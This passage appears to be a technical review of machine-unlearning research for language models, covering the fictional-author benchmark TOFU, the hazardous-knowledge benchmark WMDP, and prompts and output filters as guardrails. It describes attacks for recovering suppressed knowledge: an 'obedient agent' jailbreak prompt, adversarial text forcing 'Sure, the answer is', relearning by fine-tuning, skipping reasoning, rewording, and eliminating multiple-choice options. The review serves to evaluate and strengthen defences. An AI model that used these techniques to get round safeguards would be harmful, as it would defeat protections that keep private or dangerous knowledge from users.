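| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO with IDK | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

IDK fine-tuning ties with NPO and AltPO, far behind the leaders, when the ranking includes privacy. Leaving privacy out puts it last by a wide margin and moves gradient difference from last to first. Dorna and colleagues don't claim to know which ranking is right.

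One reason for the reversal is that a retain-only model scores only 0.31 for forgetting. Gradient difference scores 0.97, making the true answers far less likely than they would be in a model that had never seen them, and the privacy attacks detect this. This fails the strict standard, but it may not matter if a developer only wants to stop the model from giving the answers.

IDK fine-tuning has the opposite problem. Its forgetting score of 0.08 means it barely changed the probabilities. Most of these metrics measure how likely the true answer is after the question, sometimes with the first part of the answer supplied, so they can detect knowledge that remains in a model that has only learned to open with "I don't know". Dorna and colleagues list only 20 combinations of settings for IDK fine-tuning, although they allotted 27 trials to each method, but seven more trials would hardly have closed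 a gap this big.

Both IDK methods in the table train the model to say "I don't know", but DPO also lowers the probability of the true answer. Its forgetting score is 0.56, compared with 0.08 for the other method. NPO lowers that probability without teaching any replacement and scores 0.52. Nearly all the measured forgetting therefore comes from making the true answer less likely. Training on "I don't know" mainly affects what the user sees in its place.

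### Getting the answers back

If IDK fine-tuning mostly changes how an answer begins, asking in a different way should recover the knowledge. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with several attacks. One prompts the model to play an absolutely obedient agent. Others include example questions and answers in the prompt, or search for a string of text that makes the model start its reply with "Sure, the answer is".

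The attacks achieved little on TOFU. Chen and colleagues turned the questions for the 5% set into fill-in-the-blank form and kept the 80 that the original model could answer. ROUGE fell from 0.732 to 0.212 after IDK fine-tuning and to 0.264 after NPO. The best attack on each model raised ROUGE only to 0.317 and 0.304, respectively. IDK fine-tuning did about as well as NPO by this measure, but ROUGE favors refusals, and a gap of 0.05 on 80 questions is weak evidence of a difference.

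The gap between the two models widened when Chen and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at a setting that makes the output highly random. The best of the 50 scored 0.675 on average for the IDK model and 0.501 for the NPO model, compared with 0.911 before unlearning. Some matches must be luck, but both models had 50 tries, so the difference suggests that more of the knowledge could be recovered from the IDK model.

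Results were much worse for knowledge from the original training. Chen and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people, and trained Llama-3-8B to forget 30 of them. IDK fine-tuning lowered ROUGE from 0.794 to 0.456, but the obedient-agent prompt alone raised it to 0.805, slightly above where it started. They conclude that refusal-based methods are less robust than preference-based ones. Their figures only partly support this, because NPO scored 0.869 before any attack and so had forgotten nothing that an attack could recover. DPO with made-up facts as the preferred answers, which is close to AltPO, was more robust, rising from 0.588 to at most 0.673 under attack.

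Further training is a stronger attack, and TOFU may make it unusually easy. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the 10 authors in the 5% set, then tried to bring back their full names with two kinds of harmless training data. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions.

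Training on the similarly worded questions worked far better, although they never mention the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of training on these questions brought the names back, while training on questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, however long it continued. The same pattern held for NPO and for SCRUB, another unlearning method. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest but was much easier to reverse.

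This suggests that the unlearning had partly taught the models not to complete a certain kind of sentence, and that training on such sentences reversed this. IDK fine-tuning seems likely to have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because it teaches little more than a new response to a familiar kind of question. One easy remedy, which any of these methods should be able to use, is to reword the forget-set questions in many different ways before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues found that this made relearning harder, sped up the forgetting and reduced the damage to utility for the methods they tested.

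### Models that reason before they answer

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer, so forgotten facts can appear in the reasoning as well as in the answer. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added reasoning to all of TOFU's questions and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the result. They compared three forms of IDK fine-tuning. A flat version replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". An answer-only version replaces the answer and leaves the reasoning out of the training loss. A reasoned version trains the model to write reasoning that works through the question, becomes less certain and concludes that the model can't answer.

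The table compares these with gradient ascent applied only to the reasoning, which was generally the best way of using gradient ascent. All the columns except the last are for the 1% forget set.

| Method | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Average | Average, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Answer-only IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
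| Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent on reasoning | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The answer-only version fails most clearly. The model still works out the true answer in its reasoning before answering "I don't know", so anyone who can read the reasoning gets the fact.

The reasoned version has the best average on the 1% set, although it loses more utility than the other two. But on the 10% set, it is only barely ahead of the flat version, and gradient ascent on the reasoning beats both. Unlike TOFU's forget quality, the forgetting scores are also biased toward refusals, and all of these results come from one fairly small model.

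In some cases, even the suppressed answers were easy to recover. After four passes over the 1% forget set, the flat version seemed to have removed the answers completely when the model reasoned normally, but many came back when Yoon and colleagues made it skip the reasoning and answer at once. This required no special prompt or extra training, only a change in how the model generates its reply, which anyone running the model on their own computer can make.

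## Prompts and filters on the fictional-author benchmark

A developer could also try to keep a model from revealing information about TOFU's fictional authors without changing the model, by instructing it not to discuss them or by checking its answers before the user sees them. Thaker and colleagues tried both methods on the copy of Llama-2-7B that Maini and colleagues had fine-tuned on all 200 authors.

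A one-line instruction had partly worked for Harry Potter, but here it didn't change the model's answers at all. The model had memorized most answers word for word, and training it to recite them may also have taught it to ignore other text in the prompt. Output filters worked much better.

### Four output filters

Two of the filters were language models, GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B without TOFU training. Each received the list of forgotten authors and checked whether an answer contained information about any of them. The third was a small classifier that Thaker and colleagues trained on top of a frozen Llama-2-7B, with a separate version for each forget set. The fourth searched the answer for the forgotten authors' names.

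In each cell below, the first number is the share of forget-set questions the system refused. The second is the share of questions about the other authors that it still answered correctly.

| Filter | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 |
| Plain Llama-2-7B | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 |
| Trained classifier | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
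| Name search | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 |

Plain Llama-2-7B has the highest forget score on the 5% set, but only because it blocked nearly everything. Its retain score recovered slightly when the list of names grew from 10 to 20, so the list's length can't fully explain the overblocking. Thaker and colleagues wonder whether it matters which names are on the list.

Training a classifier solved most of this problem and needed only one GPU. However, TOFU uses the same questions for training and testing, so the classifier may have benefited from training on the test examples.

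Thaker and colleagues thought GPT-4 might be an unusually good filter because it had invented the fictional authors. But it did hardly better than the name search on the 10% set, so it probably succeeded mostly by recognizing names. They also point out that a hospital with private patient records might not be able to send its model's answers to an outside service.

### Why a name search works

Each TOFU question is about exactly one author, whose name appears in either the question or the answer. The first search for names checked only the answers, so it would have missed a reply like "His father was a florist" when the question had already named the author. This probably explains the scores of 0.94 and 0.92.

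In a later paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) searched the question as well. The forget score rose to 1.0 on the two smaller sets and 0.997 on the largest, where the only miss was a question-answer pair that gave only a surname. The retain score stayed at 1.0. The filter also did not trigger on TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, since none mentions a fictional author.

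On TOFU, a few lines of code that match author names can separate the forget set from the retain set almost perfectly. A method that does well at refusing questions from the forget set and answering those from the retain set may therefore have learned little more than a list of names. Name matching would work much less well for real people, who share names, use nicknames and appear in texts that describe them without naming them.

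The name search also breaks the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong and correct answers. If the correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro mostly writes historical fiction" and a wrong one is "Carmen Montenegro mostly writes romance", the filter blocks both. Each then has zero probability of reaching the user, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. Most of the paraphrased answers contain the author's name, so the ratio is undefined for most questions and can't be used to calculate forget quality.

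Thaker and colleagues suggest instead having the system choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. They argue that any unlearning metric should give a meaningful result for a simple guardrail. That seems right even if the goal is real removal, because a good metric for removal should give a filter a bad score rather than no score. Currently, a paper that ranks methods only by forget quality can't include filters in its ranking, even though they take very little compute.

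### Asking about two authors at once

TOFU's weaknesses matter because much research relies on it. Thaker, Hu and colleagues found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and another benchmark, WMDP, together accounted for 31% of the papers.

When each prompt contains only one question, a method can score well just by sorting prompts into two groups. To make sorting harder, Thaker, Hu and colleagues put two questions in one prompt. One asked for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, who was in the forget set, and the other asked for the name of an author born in Accra in 1953, who was not. A retain-only model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly.

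The unlearned models didn't manage this. After IDK fine-tuning, the model refused the whole prompt. ECO uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions and then corrupts the model's internal representation of them, but it let this prompt through, and the model named both authors.

Using the 10% forget set, Thaker, Hu and colleagues then measured how closely the answers to the retained questions matched the correct ones. IDK fine-tuning and ECO both scored well on those questions alone, but much worse when a forget-set question came first, usually because they refused to answer either question. Gradient ascent scored about the same either way, but lower than the other two did on single questions. The name search would fail every pair, since it replaces the entire reply whenever it finds a forbidden name.

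This is good evidence that a high retain score on separate questions can be misleading. It's weaker evidence for gradient ascent, because the scores cover only the retained half of each pair and don't show whether gradient ascent kept the other half hidden. Thaker, Hu and colleagues also trained the gradient ascent and IDK models for only one pass over the data, with TOFU's default settings.

Most of the same researchers later built *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark based on this idea. It joins 400 pairs of TOFU questions and includes similar pairs for three other benchmarks. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones.

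A developer could make a filter more robust by splitting a prompt into its separate questions first. That wouldn't help with a single question about both authors, such as which of them was born earlier.

### Two more elaborate prompts

A better prompt might still work where a one-line instruction failed. Researchers have tested two such prompts on TOFU, although both were designed for simpler tasks.

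In-context unlearning (ICUL), which Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju introduced in *In-Context Unlearning*, uses examples instead of an instruction. The prompt contains the examples to be forgotten, each with a wrong label (a positive film review might carry the label "negative"), then a few other training examples with their correct labels, and finally the user's question. The wrong labels make the model less confident about the examples it should forget, and the correct ones keep it from overcorrecting. Two correct examples were too few, and four or six usually worked best.

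Pawelczyk and colleagues tested ICUL with an attack that tries to tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw, and ICUL resisted it better than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons. But they never removed more than 20 examples at once, whereas TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions. Removing 10 examples from a question-answering model cut its accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%. They call larger deletion requests infeasible with this design because each example makes the prompt longer.

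The other method, soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL), finds its prompt by training. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put 10 to 50 extra lists in front of the user's question and adjusted only those numbers, leaving the model's weights frozen. The extra lists don't have to correspond to any real words. Training minimizes

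L = L_forget + α L_retain + β L_KL

The first term rewards a generic answer such as "unknown" to forget-set questions. The second rewards correct answers to retained questions, and the third keeps the model's predictions on those questions close to what they were without the prompt. α and β weight the last two terms. SPUL is therefore quite similar to IDK fine-tuning, except that it trains only the prompt.

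Bhaila and colleagues reported that their method balanced forgetting and utility better than several fine-tuning methods, but they ran each experiment only once. They tested it on review classification and multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to produce a label, whereas TOFU's answers are full sentences.

### Six methods on the same model

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared both prompts with four methods that change the weights. All six started from the same Llama-3.2-3B model, fine-tuned on every TOFU author. The first three number columns show forget quality, which is higher when the model is harder to distinguish from a retain-only model.

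| Method | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set | Utility, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 |

The prompt methods' forget-quality scores fall steeply as the forget set grows, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the methods collapse. But forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude" (*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, 2026), and any mismatch is easier to detect with more questions.

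Solving the p-value formula for the gap D gives the size of the mismatch. It shrinks from about 0.20 on the 1% set to 0.12 on the 10% set for ICUL, and from about 0.22 to 0.14 for SPUL. Part of that improvement is only apparent, because chance alone produces large gaps when there are only 40 questions. Still, these figures give no reason to think that either method got worse with more to forget. More likely, both were always some distance from the retain-only model, and the smallest set had too few questions to detect it.

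Comparing methods on the same set is sounder. On the 10% set, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO each have a gap of about 0.04, around a third of the gap for either prompt method. They also have higher utility, especially compared with SPUL. So the weight-changing methods perform clearly better here, at least by TOFU's own standard.

The version of ICUL in this test also relied on information that a deployed system might lack. Its prompt included an incorrect answer to the question being asked, so a deployed system would first have to recognize the question as forbidden. If it could do that, it could refuse to answer instead.

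### Asking the forgotten questions differently

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the four weight-changing methods could keep the answers hidden when someone tried to extract them. They had another language model reword the 1% set's 40 questions in eight general styles, retrying when an attempt failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

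By this measure, the model with no unlearning leaked in 87.5% of cases, compared with 72.8% after NPO, 74.7% after SimNPO, 75.3% after AltPO and 84.3% after RMU. Taken at face value, these rates mean that near-perfect forget quality offered little protection against a persistent user.

Some of the leaks are clearly real. For instance, the AltPO model's output correctly stated that one invented author had won the Prix Goncourt, which would be hard to guess. But the overall rates are probably too high, because the judge could score a plausible guess as a leak. In one case, an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model's answer was an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.739.

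One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the judge counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed a real leak that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy. The judge's scores also closely followed word overlap with the true answer, and on TOFU even a wrong answer can have high overlap.

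The most important omission is the leak rate of the retain-only model, which Gupta and colleagues used to calculate forget quality. Without it, nobody knows how often a model that had never seen these fictional authors would have "leaked" by guessing. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which many people would guess from the surname. If the retain-only model's leak rate was 20%, the unlearning methods failed badly, but if it was 70%, most of them came close to the ideal.

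The test also left out ICUL and SPUL, on the grounds that their forget quality was near zero on the larger sets. But it used only the 1% set, where both had passed the usual threshold of 0.05, so the results can't show whether changing the weights gives more or less protection than a prompt.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in 2.95% of replies. That figure may be too low because the metric counts words shared with the English answer, so a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese could score zero.

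### Prompts and filters under attack

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts and filters against users who try to get around them. They compared four guardrails with their own method, energy-based unlearning alignment (EUA), on Llama-3.1-8B.

EUA changes the weights and also refuses questions. It relies on a quantity called free energy, which in its simplest form is

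E = −log Σ exp(z)

where the sum runs over the model's scores z for every possible next token. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 10 and 2, the energy would be about −10. If both scored 2, it would be about −2.7. Low energy therefore tends to mean that the model has a confident answer ready. EUA trains the model to have high energy on forget-set questions and low energy on the rest, then replaces any high-energy answer with a refusal.

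The table shows how often each system detected questions from the 10% forget set. For the attack, Yang and colleagues added text designed to counteract each guardrail's instructions.

| Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| ICUL | 77.8% | 31.4% |
| Plain prompt | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| Filter with fixed refusals | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Filter plus a prompt that checks the answer | 96.8% | 95.6% |
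| EUA | 100% | 100% |

The prompts were easy to undo, while the filters' performance barely changed. This is expected, since a filter that matches a name will detect it whatever else the user writes.

Yang and colleagues tested the guardrails under conditions that were favorable in some respects. They assumed that the filters would catch every question containing a forgotten author's name. They added the plain prompt only to forget-set questions, and it named the relevant author. This may be why the prompt did so much better than Thaker and colleagues' single instruction, although the model was also newer. The prompt also couldn't damage answers about retained authors, since it was never added to those questions. Their variant of ICUL used six refused questions about the relevant author in place of wrong labels.

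EUA still beat every guardrail, and a judge model also rated its replies higher. But its lead in detection over a simple filter is small and may be easy to eliminate. The filters probably missed questions that describe an author without giving a name, and Thaker, Hu and colleagues had already caught nearly all of those on TOFU by searching the answer as well as the question. A stronger argument for EUA is that it also changes the model itself, which matters if someone obtains the weights.

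## Prompts and filters for suppressing hazardous knowledge

A simple search for names caught nearly every question about TOFU's fictional authors. Dangerous knowledge is much harder to recognize, because a medical student and someone planning an attack might ask the same question about a virus. Researchers studying how to remove this kind of knowledge mostly rely on one benchmark, WMDP, and compare new methods with one specialized algorithm, RMU.

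### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*) commissioned the questions from academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The version used in *ICCU* has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

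Publishing questions about dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning with an early version of the team's method.

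A model that guesses at random scores about 25% on WMDP, so this is the usual target for unlearning. Researchers also check that the model still does well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Li and colleagues caution that a high WMDP score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts it knows into a working plan.

### How RMU works

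RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training makes the activations on hazardous text meaningless and keeps those on other text as they were. In the notation of *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), lightly simplified, the loss is

L = E_forget[ (1/n) Σ ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_retain[ (1/n) Σ ‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖² ]

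Each E is an average over passages, which come from the forget set in the first term and the retain set in the second. The sum runs over the n tokens t in a passage. M_θ(t) is the activation at one chosen layer of the model in training, whose weights are θ, and M_ref(t) is the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original model. The double bars with the small 2 give the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

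The vector u is a random direction, chosen once before training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as a unit vector with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The constant c sets how large the new activation should be, and α sets the weight of the retain set.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a hazardous token produces (3, 12), it adds 3² + 4² = 25 to the first sum, and training pushes the activation towards (6, 8). If a harmless token produced (3, 12) in the original model but now produces (3, 11), it adds 1 to the second sum, and training pushes the activation back towards (3, 12). After training, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector for every hazardous token, so they have little information for producing an answer.

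Li and colleagues found it enough to compute the loss at a single layer and update the weights of that layer and the two before it. The best c depends on the layer because activations differ in size between layers. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) analyzes this dependence, and the adaptive RMU variant sets c according to the size of the original activations.

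RMU needs text on the same subjects as the test questions, but not the questions themselves. For biology, Li and colleagues collected the scientific papers that the question writers had drawn on. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for relevant documents. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also prepared harmless biology and cybersecurity texts, but unlearning worked better without them because training on similar material restored some of the hazardous knowledge. As a result, the retain set included nothing specifically to protect knowledge of harmless virology.

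They did not try to remove chemistry, because they weren't sure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

### A prompt and a filter against RMU

Thaker and colleagues tested two guardrails on WMDP. One was a prompt that put this sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly."

The filter checked the question instead of the answer because a single-letter answer contains nothing to inspect. An ordinary Llama-2-7B first checked whether the question involved topics such as biology and computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it classified a question on these topics as unsuitable for such an exam, the system prompted the answering model to give a random incorrect answer.

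The RMU scores come from Li and colleagues, who applied the method to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) is an older unlearning method. All figures are percentages of correct answers. The last four rows are MMLU subjects related to the hazardous ones.

| Test | Original | RMU | SSD | Prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 50.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
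| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 35.0 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 40.7 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 46.5 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |

Guessing scores 25%, so it helps to express each drop as a share of the distance to chance. In biology, that distance is 63.7 − 25 = 38.7 points, of which RMU removed 32.5 (84%), the prompt 15.0 (39%) and the filter 16.2 (42%). In cybersecurity, RMU removed 83% of the distance, the prompt 22% and the filter 35%. RMU is therefore much better than the prompt or the filter at hiding the hazardous answers.

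RMU is much worse than the filter at sparing related subjects. In virology, which the model was supposed to keep, RMU lowered the score 97% of the way to chance, a proportionally larger drop than in the hazardous biology. The filter lowered it 15% of the way. Averaged over the four related subjects, the original model scored 58.9, RMU 45.8 and the filter 58.2. This damage hardly shows in the overall MMLU score because these subjects are only a small part of the exam.

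Thaker and colleagues note that the filter did about ten points better than RMU on chemistry. This difference doesn't measure how good RMU is, since Li and colleagues never used RMU to remove chemistry knowledge, and the RMU model's chemistry score is the same as the original model's.

The prompt is a weak option in this test. It lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, compared with 1.0 for RMU and 1.5 for the filter, and suppressed slightly less biology knowledge than the filter did. Thaker and colleagues call it a quick sanity check that may not be a realistic way to compete.

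Better engineering could remove some of the filter's disadvantages. It was a small model with no training for the task, whereas RMU used the papers on which the biology questions were based. Thaker and colleagues also suggest that the filter succeeded by distinguishing expert questions from non-expert ones. That works on these two exams, but it would also block a virologist's routine questions.

### Answering wrongly and not knowing

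A model told to "answer incorrectly" behaves differently from one that lacks the knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that doesn't know the answers picks the right option about a quarter of the time, while one that follows the instruction perfectly scores zero. To avoid the right answers that reliably, it has to recognize them.

A user could exploit this by asking the question, crossing out whichever option the model chooses, and asking again with the remaining three. After three rounds, only the right answer is left.

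A score well below chance shows that the model still has the knowledge. On the 1,273 biology questions, random guessing would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of tests, so a score of 15% would be strong evidence that the model was avoiding correct answers.

But a model that scores at chance may still be avoiding correct answers. Suppose a model normally gets 63.7% of questions right. If it follows the instruction and avoids the correct answer on 61% of questions, but ignores the instruction on the rest, it will score 0.39 × 63.7, or about 25%, without having lost any knowledge.

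The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many biology questions Thaker and colleagues' filter caught. To bring the score down to 47.5, the filter needed to catch 25% of the questions if the model always avoided the right answer when told to, or 42% if the model answered the caught questions at random. Either way, the filter probably missed more than half, assuming that the questions it caught were about as hard as the others.

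### Adding noise to the question

A better filter could catch more questions, and the system could handle them in a way that reveals less than asking the model for a wrong answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. Their method, ECO, works in two steps without changing the model's weights.

A small classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the forbidden subject. For WMDP, Liu and colleagues trained it on synthetic questions and kept the real questions for testing. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system adds noise to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. It changes only the first number in each list, which is enough to disrupt the answer.

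The strength of the noise, σ, has to be right. Liu and colleagues define d as the gap between the model's behavior and that of a retain-only model. For multiple-choice questions, they take this to mean 25% accuracy. They then try a slightly larger and a slightly smaller σ and move in the better direction:

σ_new = σ − η · [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

Here μ is the size of the trial change and η controls the size of the step. In an invented example, suppose σ is 1.0, μ is 0.1 and η is 0.5. If accuracy is 45% at 1.1 and 49% at 0.9, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.24. The fraction is −0.04 / 0.2 = −0.2, so σ rises to 1.1. This update needs only the model's answers, so it takes little compute even for very large models. Liu and colleagues tuned σ once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions, and reused it for every other model.

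The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, then on MMLU. The prompt tells the model not to answer questions in the forbidden subjects correctly.

| Model | Original | Prompt | RMU | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2 / 58.9 | 63.2 / 57.8 | 29.7 / 57.5 | 24.7 / 58.9 |
| Yi-34B | 76.2 / 72.8 | 43.0 / 61.0 | 31.0 / 71.0 | 25.9 / 72.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 71.6 / 67.7 | 46.4 / 61.9 | 32.0 / 66.1 | 25.0 / 67.7 |
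| Mixtral-8x22B | 77.3 / 73.9 | 56.4 / 69.8 | not tested | 26.7 / 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 76.5 / 74.7 | 54.4 / 71.2 | not tested | 23.2 / 74.7 |

The plain prompt did almost nothing on Zephyr-7B. Thaker and colleagues' prompt had removed 39% of the distance to chance there, though it also lowered the MMLU score much more, so the wording matters. The plain prompt worked better on the four larger models, but its effect didn't keep growing with size. It removed 65% of the distance on Yi-34B and only 43% on DeepSeek-V2, which is about seven times as large.

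ECO beats RMU on both measures in every direct comparison. Liu and colleagues also tested ECO on closely related MMLU subjects, for example by trying to remove law while keeping jurisprudence. RMU cut the jurisprudence score from 74.1 to 37.0, while ECO left it unchanged. The prompt also failed on this test. With it, the score in economics, one of the subjects to be forgotten, rose from 58.1 to 61.5.

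These results show that a trained filter can be very precise. They are weaker evidence about the noise, because Liu and colleagues had tuned it to produce scores near 25%. A good classifier and a fixed refusal might work just as well for users who only have access to the interface. Liu and colleagues chose noise because a retain-only model wouldn't give stock refusals, but matching that model matters more for privacy than for keeping weapons knowledge from users.

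The comparison with the plain prompt is also uneven. ECO used a trained classifier to decide when to act, whereas the prompt applied to every question, including harmless ones. A fairer baseline would add the prompt only when the same classifier flagged a question.

### Better filters in 2026

*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, later included a baseline of roughly this kind. The paper describes a system that detects forbidden questions and gives the model written reasoning about how to handle them. For hazardous knowledge, the detector combines a trained scoring model with a measure of how closely the question resembles stored harmful ones. If it flags a question, GPT-4o writes step-by-step instructions, and the system adds these and a safety policy to the prompt.

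On Llama-3.1-8B, DRAGON cut biology accuracy from 73.1 to 26.2 without loss on MMLU. A filter combined with a simpler prompt cut it to 45.1, also without loss on MMLU. The simpler baseline therefore achieved about 60% of DRAGON's reduction on this model.

On two other models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, the baseline's filter seems to have done little. Filtered prompting lowered their MMLU scores to 61.0 and 61.9, exactly what Liu and colleagues had reported for a prompt with no filter. A working filter would have withheld the instruction from most MMLU questions. DRAGON's lead on these two models is therefore partly due to the baseline's faulty filter.

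Wang and colleagues also compared detectors on WMDP biology. Their own detector caught 98.9% of the questions, a GPT-4o filter modeled on the one from Thaker and colleagues caught 93.1%, and a classifier of the type used in ECO caught 84.2%. But the comparison doesn't include how many harmless questions each detector flagged.

The figure for ECO's classifier is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. If the classifier missed 15.8% of questions and Zephyr-7B answered those normally, biology accuracy should be about 31%, but Liu and colleagues reported 24.7%. They tried more than one kind of classifier, so Wang and colleagues may have tested a weaker one.

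*ICCU* replaces the trained classifier with written rules. It groups the forbidden questions by meaning, and a language model writes one refusal rule for each group. The system then measures each new question's distance from the nearest groups. It answers distant questions normally. For close ones, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse.

On Llama-3-8B, the distance check and written rules together refused 96.8% of the biology questions and 3.1% of MMLU. A filter adapted from the one by Thaker and colleagues refused 39.5% of the biology questions and 14.5% of MMLU. The distance check alone refused 98.8% and 5.0%, respectively, so the written rules mainly reduced the number of harmless questions refused.

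This is a large improvement, but the comparison favors ICCU. Its forget sets are the same sizes as the WMDP question sets, so its groups seem to come from the test questions themselves. Thaker and colleagues' filter was built without them. A fair test would build the groups from one set of questions and test on another.

The accuracy figures also add little to the refusal rates. On Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 96.0% of the biology questions and lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 27.1%. If every refusal counted as a random guess, the expected accuracy would be 0.96 × 25 + 0.04 × 79.6, or 27.2%. The chemistry and MMLU figures match this calculation almost exactly. An accuracy near 25% therefore seems to result from how the refusals were scored, and it doesn't show what the model knows.

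### Harmless questions close to the dangerous ones

A filter that refuses 3% of MMLU could still refuse most of the questions that a microbiologist needs answered. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, WMDP++, but uses it only on methods that change the weights. WMDP++ adds 100 safe "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. To create them, GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP questions into 25 topics per subject and wrote four harmless expert-level questions on each.

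After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell by about 1 point on MMLU and 3 points on high-school and college biology, but it fell from 98% to 47% on the biology boundary questions and from 96% to 46% on the cybersecurity ones. None of the five methods tested did well. SimNPO had the best biology boundary score on Zephyr-7B, at 67%, but that model still answered 46% of the hazardous questions correctly.

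A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology questions. The biology questions, which were meant to be at PhD level, may also be easier than intended, perhaps because the wrong options are easy to spot. The unmodified Zephyr-7B scored 98% on them but only 72% on high-school and college biology. Despite these weaknesses, the drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it agrees with the loss in virology that Li and colleagues had found.

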